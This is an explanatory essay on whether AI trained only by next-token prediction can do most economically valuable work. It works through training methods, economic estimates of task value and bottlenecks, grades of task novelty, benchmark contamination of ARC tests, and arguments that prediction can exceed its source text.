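# Can next-token prediction alone produce economically valuable AI?

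## The argument and the training method it is about

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers build one by training a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers (its weights), to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all began this way. Their makers hope that such systems will eventually do much of the work people are now paid to do.

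Some sceptics argue that a system that learned by predicting text should fail at most valuable work, because that work looks little like anything in the recorded text. They say it is new, nobody wrote down how they did it, and it takes many steps that depend on one another. Some people find this argument nearly obvious and others find it nearly absurd, partly because "prediction" can mean one stage of training or all of it.

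### Predicting the next token

A token is a word or a fragment of a word. Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model to reduce the training loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next in the recorded text.

Take the words "The capital of France is", an example from *Process vs. Product*, an essay on the blog amistrongeryet. Suppose the recorded text goes on with "Paris" and the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.25. The loss is −log₂(0.25) = 2 bits. Training then shifts each weight a little in the direction that makes "Paris" more probable. Once the model gives it 0.5, the same token costs 1 bit. Certainty would cost nothing, while a probability of one in 1,024 would cost 10 bits, so confident mistakes are expensive. For a whole document of T tokens the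 loss is the sum

L = − Σ log₂ P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), for t = 1 to T.

Multiplying probabilities corresponds to adding their logarithms, so two tokens predicted at 0.25 and 0.5 have a total loss of 3 bits, the same as one event predicted at 0.125. Minimizing the total loss is therefore the same as maximizing the probability the model assigns to the whole document. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, write the objective as a sum of log probabilities to maximize.

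The formula has no term for truth, usefulness or profit. It treats a price list and a forum quarrel the same way, and the model learns whatever helps it predict them. Sometimes this is a real ability, such as multiplication, which helps a model predict what follows "3 units at 1,200 each, total". But a model can also reduce the loss through shortcuts. Han and colleagues give the example of a string of sums such as 5+3=8;2+1=3, from which a model can learn which symbols tend to follow which without learning to add. How often training produces the ability rather than the shortcut is an empirical question, and the answer matters a great deal to whether next-token prediction alone can produce economically valuable AI.

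### From base model to product

Pretraining is the first and broadest training stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of data, most of it from the internet. A base model is a model that has had only this training. To use one, a person supplies opening text (the prompt), and software repeatedly picks a next token according to the model's probabilities and adds it to the text. Given a question, a base model may answer it or may continue with more questions, as in an exam paper. Helen Toner, in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, classes this kind of training as imitation learning because it pushes the model towards reproducing patterns in largely human-written text. She expects it to converge on human-level performance, whereas other methods might go well past that level.

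*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a task from GDPval, OpenAI's set of test tasks from 44 occupations. An account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a prospective client, using the client's request and an Excel sheet of prices. The manager must also find certain World Health Organization standards on the web, make the quote comply with them, and submit it as an Excel file. Given the request, the price sheet and three old quotes in its prompt, a base model may well produce a new quote in the same layout with the right prices, although none of those files appeared in its training data.

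This is in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from material in the prompt without any change to its weights. What it picks up lasts only as long as the material stays in the prompt. A textbook published by Manning also distinguishes between changing a model's outputs temporarily and changing the knowledge stored in its weights. In-context learning matters to the argument because a base model gets some of this ability from next-token prediction alone. Anyone who claims that a model trained only on prediction cannot do some task therefore has to show that it cannot do it even with the relevant files in the prompt.

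Post-training covers every change made to a model's weights after pretraining. In one common form, supervised fine-tuning, developers collect examples of the behaviour they want, such as a few thousand well-made quotes each paired with the request that led to it, and train the model on them. As Han and colleagues note, this optimises the same loss as pretraining on different data. Other forms replace the loss with a reward. The model produces its own text, something scores that text, and training makes high-scoring text more probable. Training then maximises the expected reward of the model's own text, and no recorded text supplies the right next token.

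Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is the form of reward-based training in which an automatic check scores the model's output. In Toner's description of how this works for a maths problem, the model writes out a chain of reasoning and an answer, a program checks the answer, and training makes chains that led to correct answers more likely and the others less likely. Developers favour maths and programming for this because software can grade millions of attempts without human involvement. She points out that having a definite answer is not enough. Whether a chemical can be made by a given route has a definite answer, but only an experiment can find it. Similarly, a program can check that every price in the sales quote matches the sheet and that the total adds up, but the only way to find out whether the client will sign is to send the quote and wait.

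The two methods also differ in how much they learn from a given amount of text. Pretraining has something to learn from at every token, while RL on machine-checked tasks (RLVR) may go through thousands or even millions of tokens before the check returns a result, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out. Developers use RLVR despite this serious handicap, which suggests that they do not expect prediction alone to be enough.

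### The premises

Popular versions of the argument tend to go straight from the mechanism to the labour market. The Market Monetarist's *No, AI Will Not Take Your Job Within the next Two Years* (2026), a post on an economics blog, is a clear specimen. The technology is at its core next-token prediction, the post runs, and so no different in principle from a regression that returns the most likely value of Y given some other variables. This leaves out post-training altogether. It also proves too little, since calling something a prediction does not tell anyone how good the prediction can get or which jobs need more than that. A version worth testing has to fill the gap:

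- **Premise 1.** Most economic value comes from tasks that are unseen, undocumented and complex.
- **Premise 2.** Prediction of recorded text gives competence only on tasks that lack these properties.
- **Conclusion.** Prediction alone will not yield most of the economic value that people expect from AI.

An unseen task neither appears in the training data nor closely resembles anything in it. A task is undocumented if there is no record of it being performed that a model could be trained on. Advice about the task or a description of it does not count as a record. A complex task has many dependent steps, so early choices constrain later ones and errors can accumulate.

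No single author seems to have made the argument in exactly this form. It is a reconstruction, and most of the people whose work it draws on are arguing for something else. The nearest precursor is The Gradient's 2023 essay *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, which collects reasons to expect slow economic change. It describes a "long tail" of tasks that resist automation because they are missing from the training data, because nobody can easily spell them out, or because a mistake would be too serious. The first reason matches "unseen", and the second roughly matches "undocumented". The third is about the seriousness of mistakes rather than complexity, though a long chain of dependent steps makes serious mistakes more likely.

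Support for the separate parts is easier to find. On unseen tasks, Han and colleagues claim that models trained by prediction transfer their reasoning poorly to unfamiliar settings, and Second Thoughts' *If AGI Means Everything People Do... What is it That People Do?* lists abilities that ordinary jobs require but no training data contain, such as learning how a particular workplace operates. On undocumented tasks, Tom Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that the text about most tasks describes them but doesn't record anyone doing them, and Brookings' *Why gen AI can’t fully replace us for now* attributes only part of the effect of human work, sometimes a minor part, to explicit knowledge. The argument from complexity is older. *Process vs. Product*, written about GPT-4, blames training data that consist of finished books and programs and leave out the drafting and revising that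 complex work requires. Benedict Evans, in *Predicting AI job exposure*, combines two of the properties when he calls the typical job a complex mesh of things that people cannot explain explicitly.

A remark by Steven Byrnes, a researcher who thinks that human learning can do things that language models cannot, brings all three together. In the discussion under his post *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (Byrnes, 2026), he writes that models become more likely to fail as work moves into idiosyncratic private codebases full of interlocking complications that appear nowhere on the internet. But even Byrnes doesn't endorse the whole argument, and his post warns readers not to conclude that language models can't scale to superintelligence.

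The argument's scepticism comes from premise 2, since a person can accept something close to premise 1 without being a sceptic. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* also argues that most of AI's future economic gains will come from tasks that AI cannot yet perform, but it draws the opposite conclusion, that forecasters who extrapolate from present abilities will underestimate what is coming.

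### The sales quote, taken apart

The three properties rarely apply equally to every part of a job. The table below divides the account manager's work into parts. The first three rows are the GDPval task as Brand and Burnham describe it, and the others illustrate the kind of work that surrounds such a task in a real firm.

| Part of the job | Unseen? | Undocumented? | Complex? |
|---|---|---|---|
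| Laying out the quote and adding up the lines | No | No | No |
| Applying this price sheet to this request | No: new details, familiar kind of task | No | Slightly |
| Finding the WHO standards and complying with them | No | No | Slightly |
| Following the firm's own rules on discounts | Often, if the rules are peculiar to the firm | Partly: some sit in private files, some only in people's heads | No |
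| Judging how far this buyer will move on price | Partly | Mostly | No |
| Keeping the account through revisions, delivery and renewal | No, in outline | Partly: emails survive, the reasons behind them seldom do | Yes |
| Pricing a new device under a type of contract nobody has used | Yes | Yes, the first time | Often |

Although the price sheet is new to the model, the task is not unseen, because thousands of quotes resemble it. If new details were enough to make a task unseen, every task would be unseen and the term would not distinguish between tasks. The discount rules raise another difficulty, because a memo in the firm's files is a record even if it is not in the public text used to train models. Treating unpublished work as undocumented therefore overstates how much work leaves no record.

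Brand and Burnham observe that the test leaves out most of what the lower rows contain. The task arrives as a single fixed prompt, with everything relevant attached or at least findable. There is no client to ask what they want, no cluttered file system, and no company policy or strategy to keep in mind. A good quote from a model is evidence about the upper rows but rather weak evidence about the rest.

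### "And" or "or"

Premise 1 is that most value comes from tasks that are unseen, undocumented *and* complex. People who defend it often give examples of tasks with only one or two of these properties, which would be enough if the premise used "or" instead. The choice between "and" and "or" changes how hard each premise is to defend.

Suppose, for illustration, that each property belongs to tasks that make up 60% of all economic value, and that the properties occur independently. Tasks with all three then account for 0.6³, or about 22%, of value, and tasks with at least one account for 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. Premise 1 is therefore false if it requires all three properties and comfortably true if it requires at least one. In practice the properties probably cluster, since long tasks in private settings also tend to leave patchy records. Clustering narrows the gap between the two figures,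 and if the properties always occurred together, both would be 60%.

Using "or" therefore makes premise 1 much easier to defend, but it makes premise 2 harder. If one property is enough to count a task as valuable, one property must also be enough to put it beyond what prediction can achieve, so premise 2 has to hold for each of the three properties separately. A model that could do unseen tasks only when they were short and well documented would still refute the claim about unseen tasks. The sceptic could drop that property and keep the other two, but premise 1 would then cover a smaller share of value.

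If the three properties are joined by "and", premise 2 covers only tasks that have all three, such as pricing the new device under the new type of contract. Premise 2 is quite plausible for those tasks, but premise 1 becomes harder to defend, because it now requires that such tasks account for most of the value in the economy. Most of an account manager's week is spent on tasks that don't have all three properties.

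A sceptic cannot use "or" in premise 1 and "and" in premise 2, because the conclusion would not follow, even though each premise would be at its most plausible. For example, judging how far a buyer will move on price is undocumented but not complex. It would count towards the valuable work in premise 1, but premise 2 would not imply that prediction fails at it.

Byrnes's remark suggests a weaker version of the argument, in which failure becomes more likely as more of the properties are present. This is probably closer to what most sceptics believe, but its conclusion can't be reached by deduction alone. It also depends on measuring how quickly success becomes less likely as the properties accumulate, and how much economic value lies at each point.

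### What "alone" and "economically valuable" can mean

The narrowest reading of "alone" allows only a base model trained on public text and given a prompt. The model will have access to the firm's discount rules only if someone pastes them into the prompt.

A wider reading includes any system trained only with the prediction loss, whatever the data. The manufacturer could record its account managers' calls, screens and drafts for a year and train a model to predict those. Supervised fine-tuning also counts, because it uses the same loss. On this reading, whether a task is "undocumented" can change, because it depends on what someone has recorded. The limit that premise 2 describes may therefore be a limit on recording more than on prediction.

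People also use "alone" loosely, to describe a system that gets its abilities mainly from pretraining and has had light post-training to make it follow instructions. Researchers disagree about how much each stage contributes to a system's abilities, so they may disagree about whether a given system fits this description.

"Economically valuable" also has several meanings. It can mean that somebody pays for some use of the system, that the system supports a large industry, or that it can do most of the work people do for pay. Han and colleagues argue against pretraining by prediction but accept that present models are valuable in the first sense, calling them "artificial useful intelligence", systems that assist people with real tasks. The Gradient's essay starts from visions of a system at least as good as humans at all economically valuable tasks, which is a higher standard than even the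 third meaning.

If the standard is some paid use, a base model that drafts product descriptions for a paying customer meets it, and so does any model with more training. If the standard is a large industry, it could be met even if the argument is entirely sound. For example, if prediction reached only the tasks in the top rows of the table, and these were a tenth of what employers pay for, a tenth of the wage bill would still be an enormous market. The argument's conclusion concerns *most* of the value, so it doesn't support a forecast that the AI industry will collapse.

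The main disagreement is over whether next-token prediction alone can produce AI that does most paid work, and the answer depends on what "alone" means. If it means prompting a base model trained on public text, few people would defend the claim. If it means training only on the prediction loss, but with any data, the answer depends on how much work firms can record and whether a predictor can stay coherent over a long task. If it allows light post-training, the answer depends on whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities or mostly draws out those the model learned in pretraining.

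Today's leading systems don't fit any of these descriptions well, because all of them have had heavy post-training. Dwarkesh Patel, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, describes the laboratories' current bet as training on millions of verifiable tasks across thousands of practice environments, in the hope that models will develop general problem-solving skill. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* treats such efforts as a sign of weakness, because laboratories would not build in skills like making PowerPoint slides if they expected their models to learn on the job. The essay also acknowledges that teaching a common skill once may simply be more efficient than having every customer's copy learn it again. In either case, the training no longer relies on prediction alone. *Large language models are general but not that general* describes a similar effort with data,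 where researchers who want a model to do well in a niche of finance or healthcare may have to find or generate a lot of data for that niche.

Failures of current products are therefore more informative about the argument than their successes. If a heavily post-trained system writes a sales quote that a client accepts, this does not refute the argument, because the extra training may have supplied the skill. But if the same system loses track of an account halfway through the year, a system trained by prediction alone would very probably lose track of it too.

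## Which tasks produce economic value

Premise 1 is that most economic value comes from tasks that are unseen, undocumented and complex. Testing it requires a list of the tasks people do for pay and a way to weight them by value. Economists have a usable list, but their weighting methods give quite different answers about which tasks produce most of the value.

### Counting tasks and weighing them

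Economists who study automation treat a job as a bundle of tasks. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, give the example of a radiologist, who reads X-rays but also consults patients, coordinates with other doctors, manages staff and keeps up with medical research. For the United States, researchers usually take their list of tasks from O*NET, a Department of Labor database that covers nearly 1,000 occupations and describes each task in a sentence. One task it lists for online merchants is calculating subtotals, taxes and shipping costs for customers. Researchers label each task with a property, such as whether software could do it, and then add up the labels.

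A plain count of tasks gives each one the same weight, whether it takes ten minutes a month or most of the week. Results can also differ greatly depending on whether one counts tasks or occupations. In an Epoch AI analysis of remote work, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classed 34% of all job tasks as ones people can do remotely, but the five most important tasks were all remote in only 13% of occupations. An earlier study by Dingel and Neiman, which the analysis uses for comparison, found that people could do 37% of US jobs entirely from home and that those jobs paid 46% of all wages. Those two figures differ only because the second weights jobs by pay. The 34% and 37% figures are not directly comparable because the two studies used different criteria.

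Labour also accounts for only part of economic output, roughly 60% of value added in industrialised countries according to Autor and Thompson. Tasks that make up half the wage bill therefore directly account for about 30% of GDP. A sector's share of GDP limits how much its automation can add. In a talk summarised by Balsinde (2026), the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti said that making today's software tasks infinitely productive would raise GDP by only about 2%, roughly software's share of the economy.

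The marginal value of a task is the value that one more unit of it would add. Farming made up most of GDP in many pre-industrial societies but makes up 1–2% in the United States today, even though everyone still needs food. Its share is small because machines made food abundant, so an extra sack of wheat adds little value. Something similar could happen to any task that AI makes abundant.

Premise 1 reads most naturally as a claim about wages, since it concerns work that people are now paid to do. But the argument's conclusion is about the value people expect from AI, which depends on how much value additional work adds once AI has made some of that work cheap. The two measures can differ widely for the same task.

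### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, circulated in 2024 and published in a journal in 2025, the economist Daron Acemoglu uses task lists to estimate AI's effect on the whole economy. He relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, under which the gain to the economy is roughly the share of tasks a technology affects multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks.

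In his reply for Epoch AI, Ege Erdil sets out the inputs to Acemoglu's estimate. Language models could affect tasks that make up about 20% of the US wage bill. A study of computer vision found that only 23% of the tasks exposed to that technology would be cost-effective to automate. Acemoglu applies the same fraction to language models, which gives 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of tasks. He assumes that labour costs on these tasks fall by about 30%. Labour is roughly half of their total cost, so that total falls by about 15%, and 4.6% × 15% is 0.69%. Acemoglu's own figure is slightly lower, at no more than 0.66% over ten years.

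The figure is for total factor productivity, which is output for a given amount of labour and capital. Erdil describes it as a 0.7% rise in economic output. The two can differ, because output rises further if firms respond to higher productivity by investing more, but the number is small either way. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* compares Acemoglu's forecast of about 0.1% a year with one of about 1.5% from Goldman Sachs.

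Acemoglu suspects that even 0.66% is too high, because the early evidence on cost savings comes from easy-to-learn tasks. In a hard-to-learn task, the right decision depends on many features of the context, and there is no objective measure of success to learn from. For the account manager in the previous section, adding up the lines of a quote is easy to learn, while judging how far a buyer will move on price is hard. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reports that allowing for hard-to-learn tasks brings Acemoglu's estimate below 0.53%.

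This distinction only partly overlaps with the sceptic's three properties. A firm may keep full notes on every hiring decision and still have no good way to tell which decisions were right, so hiring would be documented but hard to learn. The missing measure of success is mainly a problem for training by reward, since a model trained by prediction can learn to imitate the firm's recruiters, good and bad, from the notes alone.

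The estimate is weak evidence for premise 1, even though it excludes more than 95% of the wage bill, because the reasons for excluding tasks have little to do with the premise. Much of the unexposed 80% is physical work, including familiar, simple tasks such as stocking shelves. Most of the exposed 20% is excluded because automating it wouldn't be profitable. If automating every exposed task were profitable, the same calculation would give 3% instead of 0.69%.

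Erdil objects that the method extrapolates from what AI can do now. He finds the result reasonable if AI in ten years is just somewhat better language models, but he doesn't expect that. He points to the record of similar forecasts. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do that left out programming, mathematics and answering questions, all prominent AI abilities by 2025. Erdil would instead ask how much computation and data a task intrinsically needs, taking the human brain as proof that the task can be learned. This reverses some of the usual rankings of which tasks are easiest to automate. In the exposure ratings behind Acemoglu's figure, tasks that require scientific skill count as harder to automate, but Erdil thinks scientific reasoning may be automated sooner than perception and movement, for which humans have far more efficient algorithms.

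Erdil is right that the estimate is not an upper limit. It was based on ratings from 2023, and a ten-year forecast has to allow for abilities that nobody had rated. But his objection gives less support to the view that next-token prediction alone is enough, because one of his examples of a sudden gain is the jump in mathematics when models began to reason at length before answering, and reinforcement learning contributed much to that gain.

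### What the 7% measures

*Self-building benchmarks* (del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler, 2025) used language models to write and mark practical exams for office tasks, but found only 149 of 2,058 core tasks (7%) suited to an exam in text alone. Core tasks are those critical to an occupation, and these came from 123 occupations across business and finance, computing and mathematics, and management. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed the tools and materials that each task strictly required, and judged whether a person could do it remotely and whether a practical exam was feasible. The researchers kept a task only if it needed no tools and no materials beyond text and data, could be done remotely, and could feasibly be tested by a practical exam.

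The figure is a share of the number of tasks in three groups of office occupations, not a share of wages or GDP. One language model sorted the tasks. The figure also doesn't measure how much of the work AI can do. A task failed if it needed a web browser, which many AI systems can now operate. The sales quote would have failed because the account manager has to look up standards online. Windows on Theory notes that AI has had much of its economic effect so far in software engineering, yet computing and mathematics had the lowest share of the three groups, at 3.9%.

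The 7% is evidence against the narrowest version of "prediction alone", a bare base model that takes in text and gives out text, because very little office work has that form. But the other 93% doesn't support premise 1, because needing a browser doesn't make a task unseen, undocumented or complex.

### Bottlenecks

Acemoglu's method weights tasks by their current shares, which works well enough for small changes. When machines take over a large part of a job, those shares change, and the sceptic has a stronger case.

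Suppose that a fraction h of the work must stay human and that AI does the rest λ times faster. A unit of output that used to take one hour now takes h + (1 − h)/λ hours, so the gain in productivity is

gain = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/λ).

The gain cannot exceed 1/h, however large λ becomes. If h = 0.3, the limit is about 3.3 times. For example, an account manager who spends ten hours on each account, three of them on work that only a person can do, can at best handle ten accounts in the time that three used to take. The table gives the gain for h = 0.3 and for a much smaller h.

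| Speed of AI on its part (λ) | Gain if h = 0.3 | Human part of the remaining time | Gain if h = 0.05 | Human part of the remaining time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 1 | 30% | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 81% | 6.9 | 34% |
| 100 | 3.3 | 98% | 16.8 | 84% |
| No limit | 3.3 | 100% | 20 | 100% |

In the right-hand columns, the human part grows from 5% of the working time to 84% because everything else has become fast. Speeding up the human part also becomes more valuable. With h = 0.05 and λ = 100, doubling the AI's speed raises productivity by only about 9%, while doubling the speed of the human part raises it by about 72%. If people still do that 5% because nobody has a record of how to do it, most of the value still to be gained lies in a small amount of undocumented work.

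Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such remainders weak links. In their account of US growth, machine productivity on a given task has risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than labour productivity, so automation helps mainly by moving work from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. The work that people still do holds back the rest. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives the example that computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people still decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth will accelerate only when the vast majority of weak links are gone. He holds this view while readily accepting that AI abilities will keep growing very fast, as Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out.

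Bottlenecks also concentrate the gains in the later stages of automation. In the formula, automating the first 70% of the work raises output to at most 3.3 times its original level, and automating half of the remaining 30% doubles that limit. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) finds the same pattern in simulations of the whole economy, where growth comes later when tasks depend more strongly on one another.

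None of this explains why people keep the remaining tasks. The reason could be physical, or the law could require a person's signature. In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) build a model in which the reason is a shortage of data, which is closer to what the sceptic needs. Performing a task generates data about it, and more data make machines better at it. Automation can start quickly, but with a fixed stock of capital the share of tasks left to people eventually shrinks only as a power law. If the share were inversely proportional to time, for instance, falling from 10% to 5% would take as long as it took to reach 10%. People keep the data-poor tasks because employing them is still cheaper, even where a machine could do the work badly.

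In the same model, however, the economy becomes fully automated in the long run if data from one task help with others and chains of such spillovers connect all the tasks. How far learning carries over between tasks therefore affects the value of work as well as the abilities of AI models.

Bottlenecks may also be less rigid than the formula implies, because it assumes that every unit of output needs the same mix of tasks. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. As a sector becomes more productive, its share of the economy shrinks if σ is below 1, as happened with farming, and grows if σ is above 1, as happened with British textiles during the Industrial Revolution. In its analysis of remote work, Epoch AI calculates that if AI multiplied remote labour a hundredfold or more, GDP would roughly double with σ = 0.5 and grow more than tenfold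 with σ = 10.

The analysis favours the higher figure, largely because US GDP fell by only about 9% in early 2020, when a third of workers suddenly went home. This seems weak evidence for easy substitution. Most of those workers kept doing the same tasks at home, so the episode shows that many tasks could be done remotely, but it is little evidence of whether firms could manage without the tasks that couldn't. The analysis acknowledges this reading but argues that it means more work could be automated, so the gain would be large either way.

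The speed of automation also matters, because even if the tasks AI cannot yet do hold most of the value this year, AI may take them over within a few years. Windows on Theory calculates that productivity could rise tenfold within one or two decades if AI took over a substantial fraction of the remaining tasks every year. A 2026 growth model by Davidson and colleagues, summarised in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), allows for explosive growth despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

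### When the remainder pays well

A bottleneck can take up most of the remaining hours without paying well, because pay also depends on how many people can do the work. Autor and Thompson compare two occupations that computers transformed over the last four decades. Software took over accounting clerks' filing and basic arithmetic and left them with difficult reconciliations and problem-solving. Fewer people qualified for the job, wages rose by 39%, and employment fell by 32%. Scanners and stock systems took over inventory clerks' tracking and pricing, which had required training, and left them with counting and stocking. Their wages fell by 13%, and their number grew by 175%.

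The same pattern appears across 303 US occupations that Autor and Thompson followed from 1980 to 2018. They measured the expertise each task required by how specialised the vocabulary in its description was. When an occupation's expertise requirement rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18%.

The effect of AI on the account manager therefore depends on which tasks it takes over. If it lays out quotes and checks standards, the manager is left with judging buyers and retaining accounts, and good managers become more valuable. If it learns to set the price, the manager may be left with courtesy calls that almost anyone could make. A person would still make those calls, and they might still leave no useful record, but they wouldn't be worth much. So a sceptic who points to work that AI can't do also has to show that the skill it requires is scarce. The historical figures come from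 software that followed explicit rules, though, so they aren't enough to determine which tasks AI will take over.

Autor and Thompson also object to treating the list of tasks as fixed. About 60% of US employment in 2018 was in specialties that did not exist in 1940. This supports premise 1, because a new kind of work is unseen when it first appears. That support may not last, because workers document what they do. By the time web design employed large numbers of people, they had published many tutorials about it online.

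### Objections to the premise

The simplest objection is that nobody has measured the share of value that premise 1 is about. Researchers would have to sample tasks, weighted by wages, and check whether each one resembles anything in the training data, whether doing it leaves a record, and how many of its steps depend on earlier ones. O*NET has no such labels, and its one-sentence entries can group together tasks that differ in these ways. For example, a single entry about preparing price quotes would cover both a routine quote and one for a new device under a contract nobody has used before. Exposure to language models, suitability for a text-only exam and the ability to work from home are rather poor substitutes for the missing measurement.

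A defender of prediction can also point out that much paid work is routine. Payroll, scheduling, standard contracts and tax returns are similar from firm to firm and produce many written records. This is a strong objection to the "and" version of the premise but a weaker one to the "or" version, because routine work often has one unusual feature, such as a discount rule that only one firm uses.

The objection that much paid work is routine has a limit. Employers pay for routine work today partly because people have to do it. Once AI does it for almost nothing, its price falls and the value moves to whatever is still scarce. What employers pay for work before automation is therefore a poor guide to where the value will be afterwards, and the sceptic can still argue that next-token prediction cannot do the work that remains scarce.

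But Bayesian Investor objects in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that Jones assumes production needs a fixed set of tasks, and expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, against 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. A firm may not need to automate a difficult task if it can arrange the work so that the task doesn't arise. The equipment manufacturer could publish fixed prices for its standard devices, so that nobody has to judge how far a buyer will move on price. Amazon similarly built its warehouse work around stock systems that removed most of the thinking from the job. However, a hospital buying forty scanners will expect to negotiate, and if the manufacturer refuses, a competitor will agree to.

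Premise 1 is most defensible as a claim about the tasks left after automation. There is no good evidence that most of today's wages go to tasks with all three properties, and that claim is probably false. It is plausible that most wages go to tasks with at least one of them, but this has not been measured. In the bottleneck version, a small set of remaining tasks can hold most of the value still to be gained if those tasks are scarce, hard to design away and difficult to replace with other work. This supports the sceptic only if people still do those tasks because they are unseen, undocumented or complex, which depends on what a predictor can learn.

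## Unseen tasks and how far a text predictor can go beyond its text

In the "or" version of the argument, the sceptic has to claim that a model trained to predict text will fail at unseen tasks even when they are short and well documented. How plausible this is depends on how much the task differs from the training text.

### Four grades of novelty

| Grade | In the account manager's job | Elsewhere |
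|---|---|---|
| New instance of a known task | A quote from this month's price sheet | A chess position that nobody has reached before |
| New combination of known skills | A quote for a lease in two currencies that also has to meet WHO standards | A proof that borrows an idea from another branch of mathematics |
| New kind of task | Pricing a device under a type of contract nobody has used | A puzzle game with unfamiliar rules and no instructions |
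| New field | Selling a class of product that has no buyers, prices or regulations yet | A new branch of mathematics, built to attack one problem |

The mathematical examples draw on a distinction from Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos. According to *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026), he thinks an AI that connects two existing subfields has done something quite different from an AI that constructs a new subfield.

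A new instance of a familiar task, such as a quote from a new price sheet, isn't an unseen task, so premise 2 doesn't cover it. New kinds of task and new fields are clearly unseen. New combinations are harder to classify. In the two-currency lease, for example, every part is familiar and only the whole is new. Much office work that looks original is probably a new combination of familiar parts.

People can disagree about whether two tasks are of the same kind, but *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a usable rule for puzzle games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which builds tests of machine intelligence, treats two games as probably too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. For example, if each game needs 400 lines of code, a single program that solves both would have to be 400 lines or fewer. By this rule, preparing quotes from two different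 price sheets is the same kind of task, since one program can fill in both. The rule can't be applied to judging how far a buyer will move on price, because nobody can write a program that does this.

How new a task is also depends on the model's training data. The same contract can be a new kind of task for one model but a new instance of a familiar kind for its successor, if the successor trained on a few hundred such contracts.

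### When test material leaks into training

A test of unseen tasks works only if nothing like them is in the training data. In the simplest kind of leak, a test question and its answer are on the web, the model trains on both, and a memorised answer looks like a solution. Test developers guard against this by keeping the questions private.

A laboratory can train a model for a private test if the questions closely resemble public ones. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's earlier tests, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test taker works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and applies it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* explains how a laboratory could prepare a model for the private puzzles without seeing them. A model writes more puzzles of this type and solves them, a program checks the solutions, and the laboratory trains the model on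 the reasoning that led to correct ones. After millions of puzzles, every private puzzle is close to something the model has practised.

The foundation believes that this has happened to both tests, intentionally or not. Part of its evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The foundation gave the model grids as arrays of integers, without naming the test or mentioning colours. The model still wrote in its reasoning that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, the same colours the ARC puzzles use for those numbers.

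High scores on the older tests are therefore hard to interpret. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model of that name scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1. Five years earlier, this score would have been strong evidence that a model could do new kinds of task, but today it may largely reflect success on new instances of a familiar kind.

An employer has less reason to care about the leak. If a laboratory generates a million practice quotes and its model learns to write good ones, the manufacturer gets good quotes. The leak undermines only the claim that the model can do unseen tasks. Laboratories can also avoid the problem of unseen tasks by training their models on valuable tasks in advance.

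### Why prediction can be harder than writing

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argues that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it. He is objecting to the argument that a model that learns to predict human text can at most match the ablest of the people who wrote it. A web page might list large numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. Whoever made the page chose two primes and multiplied them, which is easy. A model reading from left to right gets the product first, so it can predict the factors with confidence only if it can factor the number.

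*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* has a more practical example, which it credits to Yudkowsky and Soares. Doctors write up patients with a new disease that none of them understands. A bat farmer arrives with a cough and later develops a fever. The doctor can record both without a theory of the disease, but a model predicting the fever from the earlier part of the note needs one to do better than guess that coughs and fevers often go together.

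Learning such a theory lowers a model's prediction loss. Suppose that half the coughing patients farm bats, and that fever follows in 90% of their cases and 10% of the others. A model that ignores the farming can do no better than give fever a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 1 bit per patient. A model that has learned the connection can reduce this to about 0.47 bits. Training therefore pushes the model towards the connection even if no doctor has noticed it.

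But the training pressure may be very weak. It amounts to half a bit per patient, among trillions of tokens of text, and the model has limited capacity to learn from them all. The difficulty of *perfect* prediction is therefore a poor guide to what training produces. Suppose a model plays rock, paper, scissors and sees its opponent's encrypted move in advance. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but training would almost certainly produce a player that ignores the message and wins a third of its games. Similarly, nobody expects a language model to learn to factor very large numbers from a list on a web page.

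Yudkowsky's argument shows that a text predictor can in principle surpass the people who wrote its text, but not that any actual model has. A model can do so only if the hidden pattern is common enough in the data, and simple enough to learn, that training devotes some of the model's limited capacity to it.

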